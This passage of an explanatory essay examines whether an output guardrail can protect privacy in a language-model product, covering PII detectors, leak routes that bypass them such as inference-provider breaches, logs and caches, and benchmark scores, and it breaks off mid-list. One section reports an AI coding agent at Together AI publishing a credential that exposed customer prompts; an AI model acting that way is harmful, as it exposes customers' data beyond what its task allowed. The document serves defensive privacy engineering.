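# Can a final-layer guardrail be relied on to protect privacy and data security in a language model product?

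## What a final-layer guardrail is and what relying on it would require

A final-layer guardrail is a check that a software product runs on a language model's finished output before it reaches a user or another system. Companies that build customer assistants, search tools and office software on language models add these checks to stop abuse, dangerous instructions and made-up claims. Many also use them to protect data by looking for personal details, passwords or access keys in the answer and either removing them or withholding the answer. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI all supply ready-made components for this. Whether a company can rely on such a check to keep users' data safe depends a good deal on what else in the product handles the data.

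### One request through a pharmacy's assistant

Suppose a pharmacy's website has an assistant that can look up orders and answer questions about them for customers who log in. This is an ordinary design, and *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025) works through nearly the same one for a seller of kitchen equipment. Outside contractors wrote that report for the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The EDPB says the report does not necessarily reflect its position.

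A customer asks whether a prescription has gone out and where it is going. Then:

1. The pharmacy's software attaches its system instructions, a standing text that sets out the assistant's job (answer questions about orders, give no medical advice).
2. The software searches help pages and customer records and puts what it finds in front of the model, next to the question. This step is retrieval.
3. The model processes all of this. If the order's status is still missing, it writes a tool call, a request for an action that ordinary software then carries out. Here the action is a query to the order database. Another might ask the courier's system about the parcel, or send an email. The result comes back to the model as more text, and the step can repeat several times.
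4. The model writes its answer.
5. The final-layer guardrail checks the answer.
6. The customer sees the answer, and the product stores a log of the exchange for debugging. If another company hosts the model, that company may keep a log too.

*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) expresses the model's reply at turn *t* as *r*ₜ ~ *M*(· | *p*ₜ; *S*, *C*, *H*ₜ₋₁). The reply is drawn from the model *M*, given the user's message *p*ₜ, the system instructions *S*, the retrieved context *C* and the conversation so far, *H*ₜ₋₁. The expression doesn't separate what the model may use from what it may repeat, so if the order record in *C* lists an antidepressant, the reply can mention it.

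A product can check text at other points besides step 5. Microsoft offers customers of its Foundry platform checks at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response, and the output. The two tool checks are still in preview, as is Microsoft's control for personal information. A company can also install a guardrail product and still have no final layer. LangChain, which makes a toolkit for building such assistants, ships a detector for personal information that by default checks the user's input but not the model's answer.

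### How the check works

Most of these detectors look for personally identifiable information (PII), such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. PII is narrower than what European law calls personal data, which covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Many detectors also look for secrets, meaning passwords, access keys and other credentials.

The simplest kind of check is a fixed pattern that describes the shape of a string, such as sixteen digits in groups of four, or two letters and seven digits for one of the pharmacy's order numbers. Some patterns are paired with an arithmetic check. LangChain's card-number detector applies the Luhn test, which doubles every second digit working left from the second-to-last, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, adds up all the digits and accepts the number only if the total is divisible by 10. Nine in ten random strings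 of digits fail this test. Patterns are fast, and their author knows exactly what they will match. But they can't distinguish the pharmacy's helpline from a customer's mobile number, because both have the same shape.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a small model that anyone can download, labels every word or word fragment of a text in one pass, then uses the labels to identify stretches of text to mask. Its eight categories include private persons, addresses, account numbers and secrets. Since the surrounding words affect each label, it can treat a public figure's name differently from a private person's. In OpenAI's demonstration, the filter masks the names, email address, phone number and file number in a short work email. It also masks the date of a product launch, which is hardly private information. A classifier learns what to mask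 from the labels in its training data, and the pharmacy may want to mask different things.

The remaining option is to use a second language model as a judge. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes a written policy and the text to assess, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. An ordinary classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from examples. The pharmacy could write "do not name a medicine unless the customer has named it first" and have the judge apply that rule the same day. The judge takes more time and computing power than a classifier, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. In its own products, OpenAI uses fast classifiers to pick out the text that needs a closer look, and the judge reviews only that. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for AI agents (assistants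 that carry out tasks through tools), compares four kinds of checker and chooses a language model to check both input and output, with the output check as the last point of enforcement before the user.

All of these filters can miss items they should catch and flag items they shouldn't. Recall is the share of items the filter should catch that it does catch. Precision is the share of flagged items that it was right to flag. Suppose the assistant's answers in one month contain 200 items that ought not to go out, and the filter flags 250 items, 180 of them correctly. Its recall is 180/200, or 90%, and 20 items leak. Its precision is 180/250, or 72%, and it removes 70 harmless items from answers that customers wanted. Developers can usually raise one measure while lowering the other by moving the threshold at which the filter acts.

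Once the check has flagged something, the product can redact it, block the whole answer, or send the answer to a person. In Amazon's version, documented in AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, redaction replaces the item with a label such as {NAME}, and blocking replaces the whole answer with a stock message. A third setting reports the item without changing the answer. Neither redaction nor blocking suits the pharmacy very well. The customer asked where the parcel was going, so an answer with the address masked is useless, even though the detector correctly identified an address.

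Human review handles such cases better, but a person cannot read every chat message while the customer waits, so designers limit its use. *SafeGPT* (Desai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for companies whose staff use chatbots. The guardrail first tries to rephrase or regenerate a faulty answer and calls on a person only if that fails. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* documents a toolkit in which a check can hold a tool call for someone's approval but cannot hold a final answer.

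### Privacy and data security

Privacy and data security are different, though companies tend to promise them together, and a guardrail may protect one but not the other. Data security means keeping people without authority from seeing or changing the data. Privacy means using and disclosing information about people properly, which is also required of those who have authority to see or change it.

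A language model product can violate privacy without a security breach. Das and Fioretto give the example of an assistant that talks to an insurance agent. The assistant may properly share policy details for a claim, but in the same conversation it should not share what the patient meant for the treating physician. Doing so would violate the patient's privacy even though the agent has not broken into anything and the assistant had permission to read the whole file. Das and Fioretto formalise the difference as a rule ψ(*a*, ρ), which equals 1 if disclosing the attribute *a* to someone in role ρ is appropriate and 0 if it is not. For the same diagnosis, the value is 1 for the doctor and 0 for the insurer. The rule is based on contextual integrity, the view that privacy is respected when information flows as the norms of its setting allow.

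Security can also fail without a loss of privacy. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant gives a stranger the password to a wholesaler's stock system. The password contains no personal information, and if it opens only a list of warehouse quantities, nobody's privacy has suffered. If it also opens customer records, the pharmacy will soon have a privacy failure as well.

A final-layer guardrail can look for an access key by its string, because a key should almost never appear in an answer to any customer. The string alone isn't enough to decide whether to block a delivery address, because the same address can be appropriate in an answer to one customer and a leak in an answer to another.

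### The case for a check at the end

Developers also train the model itself, using written principles or people's ratings of its answers, until it tends to refuse improper requests. *AgentTrust* (2026), a paper on checking what AI agents do with their tools, treats an outside check as a complement to such training because it needs no retraining of the model and catches mistakes that the trained model still makes. OpenAI trains its models to respond safely and also puts classifiers around them, following the old security principle of defence in depth.

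The check appeals to the pharmacy mostly because the pharmacy controls it. The pharmacy probably rents its model from another company and has little or no say in how the model is trained, but it can keep the check if it switches models. Changing the check is also quick, though how quick depends on the type. A new order-number format needs one new pattern, and a new policy for a judge needs a rewritten paragraph, but a trained classifier has to be retrained, as OpenAI points out.

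A final-layer guardrail looks strongest against accidents. Suppose a fault in the retrieval step gives the model the order of another customer with the same surname. The model has no sign that anything is wrong, and good training does not help, because the model is supposed to answer from the record. A check that compares the name and address in the answer with those on the logged-in account would stop the mistake. The pharmacy would have to write that check itself, because a stock PII detector flags an address whether or not it belongs to the person asking. Being last in the pipeline also helps against attacks. *Persona Guardrail* notes that an output check may still block an improper response after an attack has influenced the agent.

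### Three degrees of reliance

Someone may rely on a final-layer guardrail in one of three ways. They may use it as a backstop to catch what earlier safeguards miss. The main earlier safeguard is access control, which consists of rules, enforced by ordinary software, on which users or processes may read which data. They may use the guardrail as the only safeguard, giving the model unrestricted access to the records and relying on the guardrail to filter its answers. Or they may present it to a regulator or customer as proof that they have met their legal duties.

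The first two can leave very different numbers of leaks. Let *N* be the number of times data would wrongly leave a product with no safeguards, *m* the share of these leaks that earlier safeguards miss, *c* the share of the missed leaks that pass through the final layer, and *r* the filter's recall. The number of leaks that remain is *N* × *m* × (1 − *c* × *r*). Suppose *N* = 1,000, *c* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.9, which are all invented figures. If access control and other earlier safeguards miss 2% of leaks, the filter cuts the remaining 20 to about 6, a useful reduction. With no earlier safeguards, *m* is 1 and the same filter leaves 280. The estimate of 6 may be too low, since leaks that earlier safeguards miss could be unusual in ways that also make them hard for the filter to catch.

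Desai and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their system, SafeGPT, on a synthetic set containing 60 leaks. The full system, which checks both what staff type and what the model answers, missed 18. Without the output check it missed 20, and the output check alone missed 51. (These figures come from the paper's results tables, which give a recall of 70%, not the 87% stated in its introduction.) The test puts output checks at a disadvantage because the leaks were in what staff typed, which no later check can take back, and because SafeGPT's output check mainly looks for biased or non-compliant language. The 51 is therefore not a good estimate of what a purpose-built filter would miss, but the result is consistent with a final layer being worth adding to other protections and a poor substitute for them.

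A filter that works well may still not meet legal requirements, so its performance does not prove compliance. OpenAI says its Privacy Filter is not a compliance certification and calls it one component of a broader design. The contractors' report for the EDPB recommends output filters alongside encryption, access control, and limits on what a company logs and how long it keeps the logs. Under the report's approach, the company then assesses the residual risk, which is what remains after all these measures, and decides whether it is acceptable.

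### The argument for reliance

Put as an argument, the case for relying on a final-layer guardrail has five premises.

1. Coverage: the data that needs protecting leaves the product only through the final layer. An email that the assistant sends to the courier in the middle of a task would be a counterexample.
2. Recognition: when such data reaches the layer, the check identifies it, with recall high enough for the harm at stake and precision high enough that customers still get their answers.
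3. Resistance: coverage and recognition hold up when someone is trying to get the data out on purpose.
4. Evidence: the company can establish all this by testing, for its own product and its own customers' questions.
5. Legal sufficiency: the law that applies to the company accepts the check as meeting the duty in question.

The more a company relies on the guardrail, the more fully these premises must hold. If the guardrail is the only safeguard, the first four must all hold at once and almost always, because no other safeguard can compensate if one fails. A guardrail that backs up other safeguards can meet a much lower standard. It still stops some leaks with partial coverage and middling recall, and the legal premise may not be needed if other measures meet the company's duties. Both cases still require some support for the evidence premise, because a pharmacy that has not measured its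 filter cannot tell how much it can safely rely on it, even if the filter is excellent.

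## Leaks that never pass through the final layer

The coverage premise is that sensitive data leaves the product only through the final layer. In the formula for remaining leaks, *N* × *m* × (1 − *c* × *r*), coverage is *c*. Even a filter with a recall of 1 leaves *N* × *m* × (1 − *c*) leaks. For a pharmacy with no other safeguards, 1,000 potential leaks and the invented *c* of 0.8, that is 200 leaks that a better detector would not stop.

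The pharmacy sends much of its data before there is any answer to check. If another company hosts the model, the whole prompt goes to that company's servers, including the order record with the customer's name and address and the antidepressant they ordered. The final layer checks only the answer, which may be one line saying that the parcel will arrive on Thursday.

### Prompts in other companies' hands

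The host may not be the only company that receives the prompt. Inference providers run models for customers who don't run their own. Many customers reach them through a router such as OpenRouter, which passes each request to one of several providers. That provider may forward the request again, to a reseller or to the lab that made the model. Every company along the way can see the entire prompt and response, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (anoni.net community, 2026). Customers can ask for zero data retention, a provider's promise not to store their prompts and responses.

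The security company Dragos tested how private these prompts are. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, published on 19 November 2026, its chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), reports that the team planted canaries in about two million prompts. A canary is a unique fake secret, so any later use of it reveals a leak. The team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. The canaries included access keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, passwords for remote login, web links and references to private code repositories, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026). The AWS keys worked, but they opened only empty accounts where Dragos could log every action.

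Dragos put each secret into only one prompt, sent once to one provider, so Dragos could trace a login with that key to that prompt and look up its model, router and privacy setting. Nobody could plausibly guess such a key, so whoever used it had read the prompt or a copy of it.

When a request passes through several companies, one canary identifies the route but not the company that leaked it. If a key leaks from a request that went from router A to provider B to reseller C, any of the three could be responsible. If requests that stop at B never leak, but requests that reach C by other routes do, suspicion falls on C. This comparison requires knowing the routes, so Dragos also designed its requests to identify the systems that handled them. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that Dragos traced about two thousand routes, several hundred of which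 included a system that Dragos could not identify.

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest breach dates from mid-July. In the largest breach, the attacker captured every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, each sent only once. The attacker tested some of the keys within hours and went looking for more credentials. The providers were also handling real customers' requests, and *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports Dragos's view that the attackers almost certainly copied those too.

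Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived, though KBY Technologies rightly treats this as an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. Whatever the cause, the model wrote no answer to those requests, so an output check would have had nothing to inspect.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention flag. The flag means that the prompt won't be stored, but it doesn't stop an attacker inside the system from reading the prompt when it arrives.

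Other leaks happened without a break-in. On an open marketplace for inference, where the cheapest seller gets the request, some sellers listed models at low prices, switched on request logging and read what came in. They seemed to be individuals on home internet connections. One seller in France took the passwords from two prompts and tried by hand to log in with them. Dragos also found a router quietly forwarding part of its traffic to this marketplace, so some people's prompts could have been sent there without their knowledge. The router's operator told Dragos that the forwarding had stopped.

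Retention settings also failed when no theft was involved. The systems of a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, fetched the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. This also happened with prompts sent through US companies that resell the lab's models. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its link in a chat on the workplace app Feishu, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had told the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted it had a stored copy of the full prompt. A stored copy of the link alone would have been enough. That would be a smaller failure, but part of the prompt would still have been stored for more than three weeks after the request.

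### What a silent canary is worth

Some canaries give better evidence than others. A login attempt with a planted password shows that someone read the prompt and tried to exploit it. A visit to a planted link may only show that an automated scanner followed it. In *Dragos*, Cornelißen (2026) mentions a large US provider that fetched a link more than two months after a single request to its search service. That suggests the provider kept the link, but not that anyone stole it.

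An unused canary is limited evidence that prompts are safe, because someone who steals a prompt for its medical details and ignores the key sets off no alarm. If none of *n* canaries is used, a common statistical rule puts the rate of theft followed by use of the key below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so 1,000 unused canaries would suggest a rate below 0.3%. But the rule assumes that every request runs the same independent risk. The thefts in the largest breach came from a few short windows, so a provider could pass this test one week and have a major breach the next.

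The study also can't give a breach rate for the industry, because Dragos chose which services to test. Dragos names none of the three providers, so the pharmacy can't use the results to pick a safer one. The study does show that a company's data can leak after it is sent to a provider that promised zero data retention, with no sign of the leak in the answers the company gets back.

### How the providers responded

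Three days after Dragos published, OpenRouter removed three providers, withdrew zero data retention status from 125 endpoints (providers' entry points for particular models) and notified all customers who might be affected, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). Some of the 125 withdrawals were precautionary. The company says the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It is adapting the canary method for continuous use and checking network paths for requests that providers forward to third parties. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has said whether the three removed providers are the three that Dragos found breached.

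Several companies have published accounts of their own. Cornelißen summarises two that concern live requests:

- Phala said an attacker took over an inference server that was in service without its full security hardening, and could read requests as the server processed them. The affected requests went to one DeepSeek model through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November.
- Novita said a routing fault sent some requests for MiniMax models on to MiniMax's own service, further than customers had been led to expect. Third parties may have read or stored the contents. Novita gave no dates.

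MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published its own notice on 24 November. It said a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them, including links from requests marked zero data retention. MiniMax has disabled the mechanism on the paths it has confirmed and deleted the stored links. It says it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or responses had reached third parties, apart from the opened links. According to the anoni.net community, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax models, told users of three of those models to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

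The pharmacy can reduce this exposure, mostly through what it buys and where it sends requests. Dragos recommends that customers choose the upstream providers themselves, check that a privacy setting changes where requests go, and avoid reseller marketplaces. Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes some intermediaries, though that company can still suffer a breach. Running an open model on the pharmacy's own machines keeps prompts off other companies' servers. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work.

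### Logs and stored files

Data can also leak from the product's logs long after the customer has read the answer. If the product logs the model's raw answer before checking it, the log keeps the address that the filter removed from the customer's screen. Logging only the checked answer fixes this, but the log may still hold the prompt, which includes the whole order record.

*302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in October on a much larger exposure of stored material at 302.ai, a platform that sells access to many AI models and tools. The 17.6 million files included private AI chats and business documents, but the count doesn't show how many people were affected or how sensitive a typical file was. Anyone who can open a stored chat reads it directly from storage, so the model doesn't have to write anything and a filter on new answers never runs.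 Even an answer that the filter correctly let through, because it was going to the right customer, becomes a leak when a stranger opens the file.

### Answers and records that reach the wrong customer

Software faults can also show one customer's data to another, as in an early, well-documented case at ChatGPT. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023) traces the leak to a bug in an open-source library that ChatGPT's servers used to reach a cache, a fast temporary store of user information. Many users' requests shared the same connections, each of which worked like two queues, one for requests and one for responses. If the server cancelled a request after it had entered the first queue but before its response had left the second, the response stayed there, and the next user's request could receive it.

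A fault involving ChatGPT's cache let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window, including names, email addresses, payment addresses and the last four digits of card numbers. The data came from the cache through ordinary web software, so a check on the model's answers would not have run. OpenAI's repairs included an extra check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. This check compares identities, so it doesn't need to recognise personal data.

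A fault at the model's host could also send one company's answers to another. The web security vendor cside wrote that for a few hours on 5 June 2026, Anthropic's Claude service for developers appeared to return responses meant for other users. Anthropic's status page recorded elevated errors on many models but described no data leak, and cside sells a product for such problems, so the report is best treated as unconfirmed. If such a fault sent another company's answer to the pharmacy, the pharmacy's final layer would inspect it and might stop it before the customer saw it. But that layer would never see an answer meant for the pharmacy that went to the other company instead.

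### Actions that come before the answer

An assistant with tools can disclose data before it writes its final answer. If the pharmacy's assistant names the medicine in an email to the courier, the courier can read it before the customer gets a reply. The final answer might be "I've contacted the courier", which contains no private data for a filter to catch.

Together AI, an inference provider, disclosed a leak of customer prompts on 21 November 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent working on one of the company's public code repositories published a credential there. The credential gave access to a private repository of customer prompts that Together had collected for testing, and an outsider downloaded them. The samples came from requests to three models, mainly on four days in June and July. TrustList's *Together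 AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider then tested secrets found in the prompts. Five of the credentials in the samples were decoys that security researchers had planted.

The customers' data leaked because the agent published a key that gave access to it. A filter that looked only for customer data in the agent's output would have missed the key. A check for secrets in the code might have caught it, but that check would have had to run on the act of publishing itself. Together has since tightened its rules for coding agents and made zero data retention the default for new accounts, according to Cornelißen. Zero retention would leave fewer stored prompts for a stolen key to expose.

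### A filter at every exit

Someone who favours filters could reasonably reply that a product should have one wherever data leaves. The pharmacy could check each prompt before it goes to the host, each tool call before it runs and each log entry before the product writes it. Microsoft's and Pydantic's products already support checks on tool calls.

Such a filter would help a good deal with prompts. The pharmacy's software could replace the customer's name with a placeholder before sending the prompt, then put the name back into the answer. The host would never receive the name, so no one could steal it from there. The filter would have to run on the whole prompt, after retrieval and again after every tool result, because a check on only what the customer typed would miss the order record the software adds later. It would also have to leave in whatever the task requires. For example, if a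 customer writes that the courier can't find their house, the model may need the real address.

How the filters combine also matters. Suppose each catches 90% of the items it should. If the same address goes into a prompt, a tool call, a log and an answer, all four filters have to catch their copy. The chance of that is about 66% (0.9⁴) if their errors are independent, and 90% if they all miss the same items. Two filters in sequence do better, since the second can stop an address that gets past the first. Together they miss between 1% (independent errors) and 10% (identical errors). Removing an item early therefore protects it better than filtering many outputs later, because an item that never enters the prompt cannot leak from the host, the host's logs or the model's tool calls.

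Filters at every exit would still leave stored data unprotected. An intruder who opens a database or a folder of old chats can take data without passing through any exit that the product controls. A cache can also mix up customers and give one customer another's data, which a filter may miss because the data is appropriate for its owner to see. Preventing these leaks requires access control and checks on which customer the data belongs to. The filters can also add a new route for leaks. If the pharmacy uses a language model hosted by another company as the judge, every answer that the judge inspects goes to that company's servers, which may keep logs.

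| Route | Does a final layer see the leak? | What addresses it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to a customer | Yes | The final layer, as a backstop to access control |
| Prompts at a router, provider or reseller | No | Removing data before sending; fewer companies on the route; self-hosting; canaries to detect theft |
| Prompts and answers in a provider's logs | No | Removing data before sending; zero data retention, with tests that the provider honours it |
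| The product's own logs | No, though logging only checked answers helps | Masking entries before writing them; short retention; access control |
| Stored chats and files | No | Access control; encryption; prompt deletion |
| A cache that returns another customer's record | No, if the record bypasses the model | Checking that each record belongs to the user who asked |
| A model host that returns another company's answer | Only at the company that receives it | Separation of customers at the host; removing data before sending |
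| An agent's email, query or published file | No | Narrow permissions; a check or human approval before the action runs |

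## How well filters recognise personal data and secrets

Relying on a final-layer guardrail assumes that it recognises the private data that reaches it. The easiest data to recognise is written out in plain form, such as a customer's name, a phone number or a password. A filter that misses these is unlikely to do well on anything subtler.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter is a useful test case because people outside the company have tested it, as well as OpenAI itself. The fullest description is *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), which OpenAI published in August. A model card is a developer's account of how a model works, how it scored and where it fails.

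### How Privacy Filter marks a sentence

OpenAI trained a small language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then replaced its final part so that it labels text instead of writing it. The resulting model has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and uses about 50 million of them for each token. It runs on a laptop, so the pharmacy could check its answers without sending them to another company.

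The filter has eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets. The first six count only if they relate to a private person. Each category has four labels, which mark whether a token begins an item, falls inside it, ends it or is the whole item. One more label marks background text, for a total of 33 labels.

One of OpenAI's own examples contains the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." If each word is one token, the correct labels are:

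| Ben | Morgan | lives | at | 12 | 3rd | St. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| begin name | end name | background | background | begin address | inside address | end address |

The filter first scores every token for each of the 33 labels, so a text of seven tokens gets 231 scores. The words on both sides of a token affect its scores, so "lives at" can make "12 3rd St." look more like an address.

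A decoder then picks the best legal sequence of labels. Leaving aside small terms for the start and end of the text, the total for a sequence *y* is

*S*(*y*) = Σ *e*ₜ(*y*ₜ) + Σ τ(*y*ₜ₋₁, *y*ₜ)

where *e*ₜ(*y*ₜ) is the score of label *y*ₜ at token *t*, and τ is a score for moving from one label to the next. Some moves are illegal. "Begin name", for instance, can't come just before "background", because the item would start and never end.

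Suppose the scores for "Ben" are 2.0 for begin name, 1.2 for single name and 0.5 for background, and the scores for "Morgan" are 1.6 for background and 1.5 for end name. (These are invented, and τ is zero for legal moves.) The main options for the two words are:

| Ben | Morgan | Total | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| begin name | background | 3.6 | No |
| begin name | end name | 3.5 | Yes |
| single name | background | 2.8 | Yes |
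| background | background | 2.1 | Yes |

Taking the top label for each word separately would give the illegal first row. The decoder chooses the second row, so the software masks both words. To avoid trying all of the roughly 43 billion possible sequences for seven tokens, the decoder uses the Viterbi algorithm, which moves through the text and keeps only the best sequence so far ending in each label.

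Users can adjust six of the scores for moving between labels. If the pharmacy added 1.5 to the score for staying in background text, the last row would total 3.6 and the filter would leave Ben Morgan's name in place. That setting would flag fewer harmless words but miss more names. Lowering that score, or raising the score for starting an item, has the opposite effect.

### OpenAI's own scores

On PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in six languages, the filter's recall was 0.98 and its precision 0.94, counted by token. OpenAI led its announcement with the F1 score from this test, 96%. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so it is high only when both are. Counted by whole items, which have to match from start to finish, F1 falls to 0.926. (OpenAI also reports slightly higher scores after correcting the benchmark's labels.)

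A second set of tests helps to explain when the filter works. De Bourcy and colleagues had language models write simple English sentences containing one private item. In some, a cue came first, as in "This is my home landline number:" followed by the number. In others the cue came afterwards, and in the rest the item stood alone. There were about 1,200 examples of each kind. Recall was:

| Item | Cue before | Cue after | No cue |
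|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Account number | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.797 |
| Private web address | 0.942 | 0.872 | 0.835 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Private date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Secret | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| All items | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

An email address is recognisable by itself, but a string of digits could be a phone number, a parcel number or a quantity of stock. A date is private only if it relates to a particular person. Without a cue in the surrounding text, the filter has little basis for classifying either one. A cue helps more when it comes before the item, which is harder to explain because the filter reads in both directions. One possible reason is that OpenAI originally trained the model to read from left to right.

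These figures are a problem for the pharmacy, because delivery addresses are among the data its assistant handles most. It could instruct the assistant to write "Delivery address:" before every address, which should help the filter a little. But in this test, the filter missed more than half of the addresses even when a cue came before them.

The filter's results on secrets were mixed. On CredData, a collection of program code containing credentials, token recall was 0.965 and precision about 0.75. OpenAI had trained the filter to separate real credentials from the sample keys and placeholders that programmers leave in code, so this test was close to its training. In the simple sentences, recall for secrets was only 0.708, even with a cue in front. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that the filter may miss credential formats that are new or specific to one project, and may flag harmless random-looking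 strings. The pharmacy can write a pattern for the access keys that its own systems issue, but passwords are harder because they follow no particular format. Customers hardly ever need to receive a credential from the assistant, so false alarms matter less here than with addresses, and it makes sense to choose settings that favour recall.

The filter did worse on SPY, a synthetic set of legal questions and medical consultations, where its recall was 0.795 and its precision 0.414. Precision was low partly because SPY marks only details about the person asking the question, so masking the name of that person's doctor counts as a mistake. The pharmacy might well want that name masked. Recall was lower partly because SPY contains unusual kinds of account number that the filter had not learned.

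All of these items were in roughly standard form. When OpenAI tested nine sets of items in altered formats, recall ranged from 0.631 to 0.976.

### What other testers found

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran OpenAI's filter on 32 benchmarks without extra training. On 2,000 texts from PII-Masking-300k, its F1 for whole items was 0.855, compared with the 0.926 that OpenAI reported. Some of the gap may be because OpenAI had corrected some of the labels by rule and left out kinds of item that its filter has no category for.

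Uppala's customer-support benchmark is the closest to the pharmacy's case. On its English texts the filter found 84% of the private items, but only 46% of what it flagged was correct. It did very well on email addresses (F1 of 0.975) and phone numbers (0.920), and badly on names (0.394) and addresses (0.304). On financial texts, it found only 49% of the private items, but 64% of what it flagged was correct. It found card and account numbers but missed details in running prose, such as someone's employer.

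Measured recall also depends a good deal on how testers count a hit, as three sets of figures for SPY show. OpenAI counted tokens and got 0.795. Uppala required an exact match of the item's boundaries and got about 0.82. Zaratiana, Lewis and Hurn-Maloney (2026), in *GLiNER2-PII*, also required the right category and got 0.64 on 100 legal texts and 0.67 on 100 medical ones, compared with 0.72 and 0.68 for their own detector. The strictest rule slightly understates how well a filter stops leaks, since an account number masked as a phone number is still masked. Token counting can overstate it, because a filter may score well by masking "12 3rd" in an address even if the rest still reveals roughly where someone lives.

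Real documents are much harder than most of these benchmarks. Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, tested several filters on 1,067 narratives from US police reports. California requires prosecutors to make a first decision on charges without seeing names or mentions of race, and the three researchers had built a system, bc2, to remove them. They counted a narrative as a failure if even one name was left in it:

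| Filter | Narratives with a name left in |
|---|---|
| None | 97.8% |
| Microsoft Presidio | 71.3% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 66.6% |
| GABRIEL, an OpenAI tool, running on GPT-5.4 | 22.8% |
| bc2, first version | 11.1% |
| bc2, revised version | 2.1% |

This scoring method is severe, which explains how a filter with good recall can do so badly. If a narrative has 20 names and a filter catches each with a probability of 0.95, it will catch all 20 only about 36% of the time. Most of the pharmacy's answers would contain one or two names, so far fewer would fail. Privacy Filter also leaves public figures' names alone by design, which may have lowered its score here.

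The result for bc2 probably overstates its performance because, as Walia and colleagues acknowledge, they found its mistakes on the same narratives they used to score it. Even so, bc2 uses GPT-4.1, a much older model than the GPT-5.4 that GABRIEL uses, so detailed instructions about what police reports contain seem to have mattered more than a newer model.

Presidio, the other free filter in that table, is a toolkit that combines the older methods. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on keeping personal data out of automated payments, describes how it works. Presidio uses patterns to find items such as email addresses and card numbers, and a separate language-processing model to find names. Each finding gets a score between 0 and 1, and Presidio drops any that score below a threshold set by the user. The scores are rough weights, not probabilities. A pattern match gets 0.85 or 1.0, depending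 on whether it passes an arithmetic check, so a user who sets the threshold at 0.9 hoping to be 90% sure will discard every match that scored 0.85.

On an easier test, in *Redacting Personal Data* (2026), Presidio caught all 900 private items in 100 documents. Patterns alone caught 800 and missed all 100 names of people listed as references. Patterns took about 0.2 milliseconds per document and Presidio about 38, a difference that a customer waiting for an answer would not notice. The test required a list of harmless terms for the filters to leave alone, because without it the filters that use a model would have masked "pallet jack", a piece of warehouse equipment.

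The same toolkit therefore caught everything in one test and left a name in seven out of ten documents in another. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *RedactionBench* that the popular synthetic benchmarks don't resemble real documents. A typical text in those benchmarks has three to seven private items, while a typical document in RedactionBench has 108 labelled stretches of text. They labelled 200 documents by hand, about half based on real ones, and tested 35 models. Their score is roughly the share of clearly private items that a model masks, with deductions for masking harmless text. Privacy Filter scored 0.58, level with the best of the other small detectors, and large frontier models using editing tools averaged 0.71.

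People also make mistakes when identifying private information. On a subset of 48 documents, Brynjólfsson and colleagues found that the pooled choices of human volunteers scored 0.77, while the frontier models averaged 0.81. The volunteers masked about 89% of the items that the researchers considered private in any setting. Having the pharmacy's staff read every answer would not bring recall to 100%.

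### Five gatekeepers on the same leaks

Privacy Filter and Presidio both mark items within a text. A gatekeeper makes a simpler decision, whether a whole output contains a leak. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, compared five of them in March. They put a made-up personal detail in a prompt and asked a model to reason step by step about what the detail was. They repeated this 100 times for each of 11 kinds of detail and six models, and counted a leak whenever the detail reappeared in the reasoning or the answer. The five gatekeepers were:

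- a set of fixed patterns
- a classifier that learned which words and word pairs tend to appear alongside private details
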